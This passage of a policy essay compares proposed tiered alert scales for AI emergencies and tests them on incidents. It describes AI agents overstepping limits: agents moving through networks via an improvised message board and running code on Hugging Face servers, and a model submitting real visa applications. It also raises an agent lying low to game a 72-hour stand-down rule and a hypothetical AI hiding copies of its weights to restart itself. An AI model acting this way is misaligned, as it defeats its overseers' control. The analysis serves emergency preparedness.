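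Written criteria can make the decision easier to defend, because an official who follows them can point to them if something goes wrong later. For example, a company might agree in advance to lower the tier once operators have stopped every known copy of an agent, revoked the passwords it used and seen no related alert for 72 hours.

However, criteria are hard to write for emergencies that nobody has seen. WOVO's *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world* gives the wide variation between volcanoes as one reason there is no standard international scale, apart from aviation colour codes. The Philippines uses a five-point scheme for several volcanoes but sets separate criteria for each. AI systems also differ, and they change faster than volcanoes do. A capable agent that knew about the 72-hour rule could satisfy it by staying quiet for three days. Criteria for lowering a tier can also be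 so strict that they are never met, which would keep the company at a raised tier permanently.

### Who may declare a tier

Senior officials can see the wider consequences of a tier and have the authority to enforce it, but they take longer to reach and have more to lose politically. Technical staff are closer to the evidence. In Britain, for example, the Security Service and a centre of terrorism analysts review the national threat level. Giving the decision to technical staff doesn't entirely remove the pressure, however. The volcanologists at Sinabung did not order evacuations, but they still chose the level with an evacuation in mind.

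An AI company could let any on-call operator declare the lower tiers and reserve the highest for executives. Operators would then act sooner, but different people would apply different standards, and some would raise false alarms. Requiring two people to agree would reduce those mistakes but take longer.

The company could also let one person raise a tier but require several to lower it. This is sensible if an agent may still be active, but it makes the alert more likely to stay high after the danger has passed. The rule would work better with a scheduled review where those who want to keep the tier have to give their reasons in writing.

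## How the scales proposed for AI emergencies measure up

Three research papers and a guide from a Chinese standards committee offer ways to grade an AI emergency. Only one of the four lists steps for containing an AI system at every tier, and only one comes with a trial on past incidents, run by its own designers. "Level 1" can be the mildest tier or the worst, depending on the scale.

### Four ways to grade an emergency

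The warning levels from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues look most like a conventional warning scale. The levels are adapted from a method used by intelligence agencies, which decide in advance what signs would precede an attack and then record each one that appears. For loss of control, the seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Level 0 means nobody has observed any of them.

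| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

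Gruetzemacher defines three classes by how disruptive the response is. Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data centre, Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, and Class 2 measures shut it down. Each class has a set of measures that somebody has to authorise step by step, for use against an AI that resists control, and a set of circuit breakers for accidents. The Class 0 circuit breakers include automatic kill switches and checkpoints where a person must approve what happens next. In Class 1, regulators order emergency shutdowns and split up national networks, and in Class 2 several countries shut systems down together. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers mostly unsuitable for Class 2, though, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

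Gomez and colleagues use eight criteria to decide whether an incident needs an international response. "Discard" means it doesn't, "alert" means countries should share information or offer support, and "escalate" means they need to coordinate. An incident escalates at once if an AI system helps somebody with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a model's weights leave the developer's systems without permission, or if the developer loses control. Other incidents usually escalate only if they cause severe harm and require international containment. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems or countries share. Since "discard" is the normal state, this framework has two tiers.

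The Chinese scheme is already official guidance. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes national cybersecurity standards, adopted it in September 2025 for providers of generative AI and the departments that respond to incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A 2024 draft called the levels particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft graded incidents by their effects on business operations and data, the size of business losses, and the harm to society.

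The table compares the four schemes on the qualities that earlier evidence suggests a good scale needs.

| Scheme | Tiers | Does each tier have its own action? | Could a stranger order the labels? | Rule for moving between tiers | Reported trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 5 | Not yet | Yes, from the numbers | Upwards only, with gaps | None |
| Gruetzemacher | 3 | Yes | Mostly, but Class 0 sounds normal | Up by judgement, down after verification | None |
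| Gomez and colleagues | 2 | Yes, for governments | Probably | Eight criteria for moving up | Ten past incidents |
| Chinese AI guide | 4 | Two reporting speeds, with company plans for the rest | From the words, but the numbers need explaining | Graded by losses and social harm | None |

### Tiers with and without instructions

Gruetzemacher's classes have distinct actions because each class is defined by its action. The drawback is that the definitions don't help an official classify an incident. An incident is Class 1 if it merits restrictions on critical infrastructure, but the definition gives no way to tell whether it does. The paper deliberately leaves out how to detect and verify a loss of control, though it does list factors for officials to consider. For an AI that resists control, these are how capable it is and how deeply it has become embedded in infrastructure. For an accident,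 they are how fast events are moving and how tightly the systems are linked. Somebody would still have to turn these factors into thresholds.

Officials would also have to know whether the AI was resisting control. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely determine it when they first sort an incident. International health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. In Class 0, a mistake about intent may do little harm at first, because isolating a system and triggering its kill switch both stop it. The mistake becomes dangerous when operators want to restart the system. Circuit breakers are meant for quick resets, but measures against a resisting AI should stay in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. Operators who are unsure whether the AI was resisting should therefore assume it was and get that verification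 before restarting it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have not yet tied their warning levels to actions. They say the levels will help organisations adopt proportionate safeguards, but they leave the safeguards to later papers. A company would presumably investigate at both Level 2 and Level 3, and until the safeguards are specified, nobody can tell whether the two levels should be separate.

Level 5 has a different problem. It is defined as the point at which corrective measures no longer work, so an instruction to shut the system down would come too late. Japan solved a similar problem by using its top evacuation level to instruct people who can no longer reach a shelter. A Level 5 AI alert might instruct hospitals and banks to switch to manual procedures.

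The two tiers in the framework by Gomez and colleagues lead to different actions, but those actions are for governments. An operator would learn whether other countries should be told about an incident, but not whether to stop the system. The word "discard" could also mislead people. It means only that no international response is necessary, but somebody in a hurry might take it as permission to stop dealing with the incident.

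TC260's guide has four severity levels but only two reporting speeds, so at least two levels share a speed. Companies also have to prepare their own measures for each category and level of incident. With ten categories and four levels, that could mean 40 sets of instructions. Many of these would probably be identical, and a company could merge them before training anyone.

China's national response levels are more useful because they determine who is in charge. CGTN's *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (2025) explains that county governments handle "general" events and municipal governments handle "larger" ones. Provincial governments lead on "major" and "particularly major" events, and the central government directs the response to the most serious. This would help in an AI emergency, when several agencies could each assume that another was responsible. But the system assigns an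 event to the place where it happened, and an AI agent running on servers in three provinces has no obvious location.

### Numbers and colours that clash

In China's national system, Level I is the worst and Level IV the mildest. On most of the other scales, higher numbers mean greater danger.

| Scale | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control levels (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Signs only in research or tests | Widespread incidents and measurable harm |
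| Containment classes (Gruetzemacher) | Restrictions on critical infrastructure | No such class |
| US cyber incident scale (Matthews) | Green: wider consequences unlikely | Red: significant consequences expected |
| Chinese national alerts (CGTN) | Red: an imminent and highly dangerous threat | Blue: a general threat is possible |

An American official who hears that China has declared Level I might think of Level 1 on the cyber scale, an incident unlikely to have wider consequences. A Chinese official could make the opposite mistake about an American Level 1 and prepare for a catastrophe. Writing "Level 1 of 4" doesn't solve this because it doesn't show which end of the scale is most severe. Messages between countries should spell out the severity, as in "the most severe of four levels".

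The ambiguity may already affect the reporting of AI incidents. The summary of TC260's guide calls for immediate reporting at "Level 3 and above". This covers everything except the mildest incidents if Level 1 is the worst, as in the national system, but only the two most severe levels if Level 4 is the worst. The first reading is more likely, since the draft listed its levels from the most severe down. The wording "moderate or worse" would have avoided the ambiguity.

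The same colour can also mark different levels in different countries, and the differences are small enough to be easy to miss. Red is the top alert in China, but it comes below black on Matthews' list of American cyber levels. Orange is second from the top in China and third from the top in the United States.

China's coloured warnings may not apply to AI. The emergency law, as China Daily (2019) published it, prescribes them for natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents. TC260's levels grade AI security incidents that have already happened, so they are closer to the national response levels than to the coloured warnings, which precede an event.

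The English names for Chinese levels would also confuse someone new to them. The *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) has "especially serious", "serious", "relatively serious" and "common" emergencies, while CGTN uses "particularly major", "major", "larger" and "general". A reader cannot easily tell whether "larger" is worse than "major". The Chinese terms may be clear, but anyone planning to use the translations in joint exercises should test them on English speakers.

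### Moving up and down

The loss-of-control scale can't easily return to normal. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any of the seven signs, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared both in experiments and in real use. That evidence would put the world at Level 2 or higher. The scale could return to Level 0 only if old incidents stopped counting after some time, and it has no rule for that. America's terrorism colour code had the same fault, as officials never used its two lowest levels nationally.

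The level could also rise because people use more AI. Suppose one in a million agent tasks goes wrong in a particular way. At a million tasks a month, there would be about one incident, which would look isolated. At a hundred million, there would be about a hundred, which would look like a consistent pattern and justify Level 3, although each task is as safe as before. The total harm would be greater, so a higher level might still be reasonable, but officials would need to know whether the systems had become more dangerous or were just being used more.

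Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could likewise respond to an abnormal change in the rate or severity of a known harm. They propose this mainly for continuing harms, such as the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who, according to OpenAI, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting such harm as an incident will keep a scale permanently raised, but excluding it will leave a serious problem unreported. The method needs a reliable baseline, though, and most of the data belong to the AI companies.

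The levels also don't indicate how likely the worst case is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. By the F/(F + M) rule, they are right if ignoring a real danger is more than 19 times as bad as preparing for one that never comes. Many people would accept that ratio, but a count of incidents can't show whether the probability is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

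Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures require a standard of proof that may be impossible to meet. Class 2 requires extremely high-confidence verification and approval at the highest political level, but he accepts that such confidence may not come quickly. Under the cost-loss rule, the confidence needed depends on how much worse the AI catastrophe would be than the shutdown. If the catastrophe would be four times as bad and the shutdown were certain to prevent it, a shutdown would be justified once the probability of catastrophe exceeded 25 per cent. Many people would want stronger evidence before accepting certain deaths to avoid possible ones, but a tier that requires near-certainty may never be used.

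Gruetzemacher also gives the only rule for standing down. Each measure against a resisting AI stays in force until somebody has confirmed that the threat is gone, because lifting it early could let the emergency start again. In his example, an AI splits up its weights and hides them on thousands of consumer devices. A small program monitors the news for signs that restrictions are easing, then restarts the AI. If that were possible, announcing that the emergency was over could restart it, so operators would have good reason to restore systems gradually, in a diagnostic "safe mode", before any announcement. But proving that no hidden copy exists could take so long that the restrictions became permanent.

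### A trial on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested their framework by applying its eight criteria to ten incidents, most of them real. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

The framework escalated five incidents: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that fed disinformation into AI training data. Two others led to alerts: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The framework discarded the remaining three: an alleged ricin plot, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting.

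The results are hard to score because nobody outside the project had decided in advance which incidents should escalate. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. At least two escalations also seem to go beyond the written rule. The framework requires harm at Level 4 or 5 of a five-level severity scale, but neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached Level 4 in any single category. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the framework had no method for combining those scores, so an official who applied the rule literally might not have escalated either case. The trial did expose this gap before anyone had to rely on the framework.

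The ricin case shows a second weakness. The framework discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Police had already disrupted the alleged plot, so waiting for confirmation did no harm. In a developing emergency, people may have to act while AI's role is still unconfirmed, and the first criterion could then delay the response.

Only one of the ten cases, the coding agent, was in the loss-of-control category. The researchers also worked from documents, with no time limit and no operator who had to make a decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' organisation ran two crisis simulations, but these tested what policymakers knew about loss of control, not the warning levels.

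### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is a harder test for the scales, because staff saw warning signs weeks earlier and had to decide what they meant. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers soon found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The table applies the loss-of-control levels and the escalation framework to what staff knew at each point.

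| When | What staff knew | Loss-of-control level | Escalation framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board | 1 for this incident | Discard, or alert if it counts as a near miss |
| 27 June | Agents were using the board to move through the network | Still 1 | Alert, or escalate if the developer has lost control |
| July | Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers | Between 2 and 4 | Escalate if the developer has lost control, otherwise probably alert |

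The loss-of-control scale would have given staff no reason to act in May and June. The agents were in a test, and the scale puts signs that appear only in tests at Level 1. If the level describes the whole world instead of one incident, it was already above Level 1, and the message board wouldn't have changed it. A test environment connected to real networks is not safe, so a warning scale should account for what an agent can reach.

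The level after the break-in depends on how people read the definitions. A single attack on working servers could count as an isolated incident, which is Level 2. The definition of Level 4 includes measurable harm, which the attack arguably caused, but also widespread incidents and strategic concealment. The scale doesn't specify whether one condition is enough. Once other companies had found similar cases, Level 3 would also have been reasonable. Officials would have had no instructions to follow at any level.

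The escalation framework could have been triggered sooner, because it applies once developers lose control, even before anyone is harmed. But on 27 June the people on call could still have stopped the test and may have felt in control. Gomez and colleagues rated the case of the coding agent that attacked a maintainer as only an alert, so they don't treat every disobedient agent as a loss of control. A clearer threshold would be an agent reaching a system that its task doesn't require.

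Even an immediate escalation would have told officials to coordinate with other countries, but the operators needed to be told to pause the test. Gruetzemacher's Class 0 includes the right measures for the operators, such as isolating the network or using a kill switch. However, his paper covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which was not yet true on 27 June. The break-in came in July, so staff had at least three days in which a pause could have prevented it.

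OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would probably have done better, because it has an observable threshold, a default action and a deadline. But OpenAI wrote the rule after the break-in, so testing it on that event favors it. A fair test would also include harmless alerts from the same months, to show how often the rule would have stopped useful work.

### Why a capability level is not an alarm

Companies' best-known safety levels classify models, and an emergency can begin with a model at any level, so these levels would not have filled this gap. Zhang and colleagues describe them as "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability.

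OpenAI's levels are nonetheless a good example of removing tiers that trigger no action. Its Preparedness Framework originally rated models low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. In April 2025, the company kept only High and Critical, saying the lower two played no part in how it ran the process. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical also needs them during development. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was still using the Critical threshold in August 2026.

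In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to the model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. An emergency scale could likewise activate a tier when it is unclear whether the threshold has been met, if the tier's measures impose little burden and are reversible. However, when Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A policy director at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that abandoning firm thresholds could let risk increase gradually without being noticed. A commitment attached to a tier is only useful if the company keeps it when it becomes burdensome.

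The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI use colours for a similar purpose. In their framework, a "yellow line" is an early sign of a dangerous ability and calls for more protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. China also uses yellow and red in its alerts for approaching disasters, so a headline about an AI model crossing a red line could sound like news of an emergency.

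Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached. An empty top tier gives authorities time to plan for a more capable model. An emergency scale needs a top tier for the same reason, even if nobody ever declares it.

Capability levels can also help set emergency thresholds. Suppose a miss would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an operator should isolate an agent when the probability of danger exceeds 9.1 per cent. If a more capable model could do ten times as much harm, a miss would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. The company could keep the same tiers and instructions but require operators to act on weaker evidence.

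### Official guidance since the break-in

American agencies have begun to define AI incidents but have left the tiers to companies. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the American government's term for advanced AI. The guidance tells developers to establish their own criteria and severity scores, so two companies could score the same incident differently. It lists incident severity scores as an area for future work.

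The guidance does have a useful early threshold. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises rules or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. By these definitions, the events of 27 June were probably already a control incident, and the message board in May was at least a near-miss. Staff would have had both events to record and investigate before the break-in.

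The guidance makes an exception when an attacker has tricked an agent into misbehaving. It treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count as a control incident. That distinction may help investigators later, but it could cause trouble during an alert, when an operator often won't be able to tell which case applies and should usually take the same first step in both.

"Significant" is also open to interpretation. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The State Department processed none of them and the harm was tiny, but the model had left its test and acted on a government website. A severity score based on harm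 would put this incident near the bottom. For an early warning, it is better to score how far an agent exceeded its limits, which would put the incident much higher.

Anthropic reported the episode to the government, and a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

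Existing reporting deadlines vary with severity, but they are too slow to direct an emergency response, because operators need to act long before any of them expires. Zhang and colleagues list a deadline of two days under the European code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents from January 2027.

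Legislators are also considering emergency shutdown powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises proposals in California and Congress from November 2026 for leaving the triggers undefined. None had become law when the piece appeared. If one passed without defined triggers, officials would have a top tier but no agreed way to tell when it applied.

Japan's AI Safety Institute starts from the more practical question of whether an organisation can observe what its AI system is doing and contain the part causing trouble. It warns that an organisation that can't see how far a problem extends may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. An intermediate tier with the instruction "isolate the affected agents" is therefore useful only if operators can identify them.
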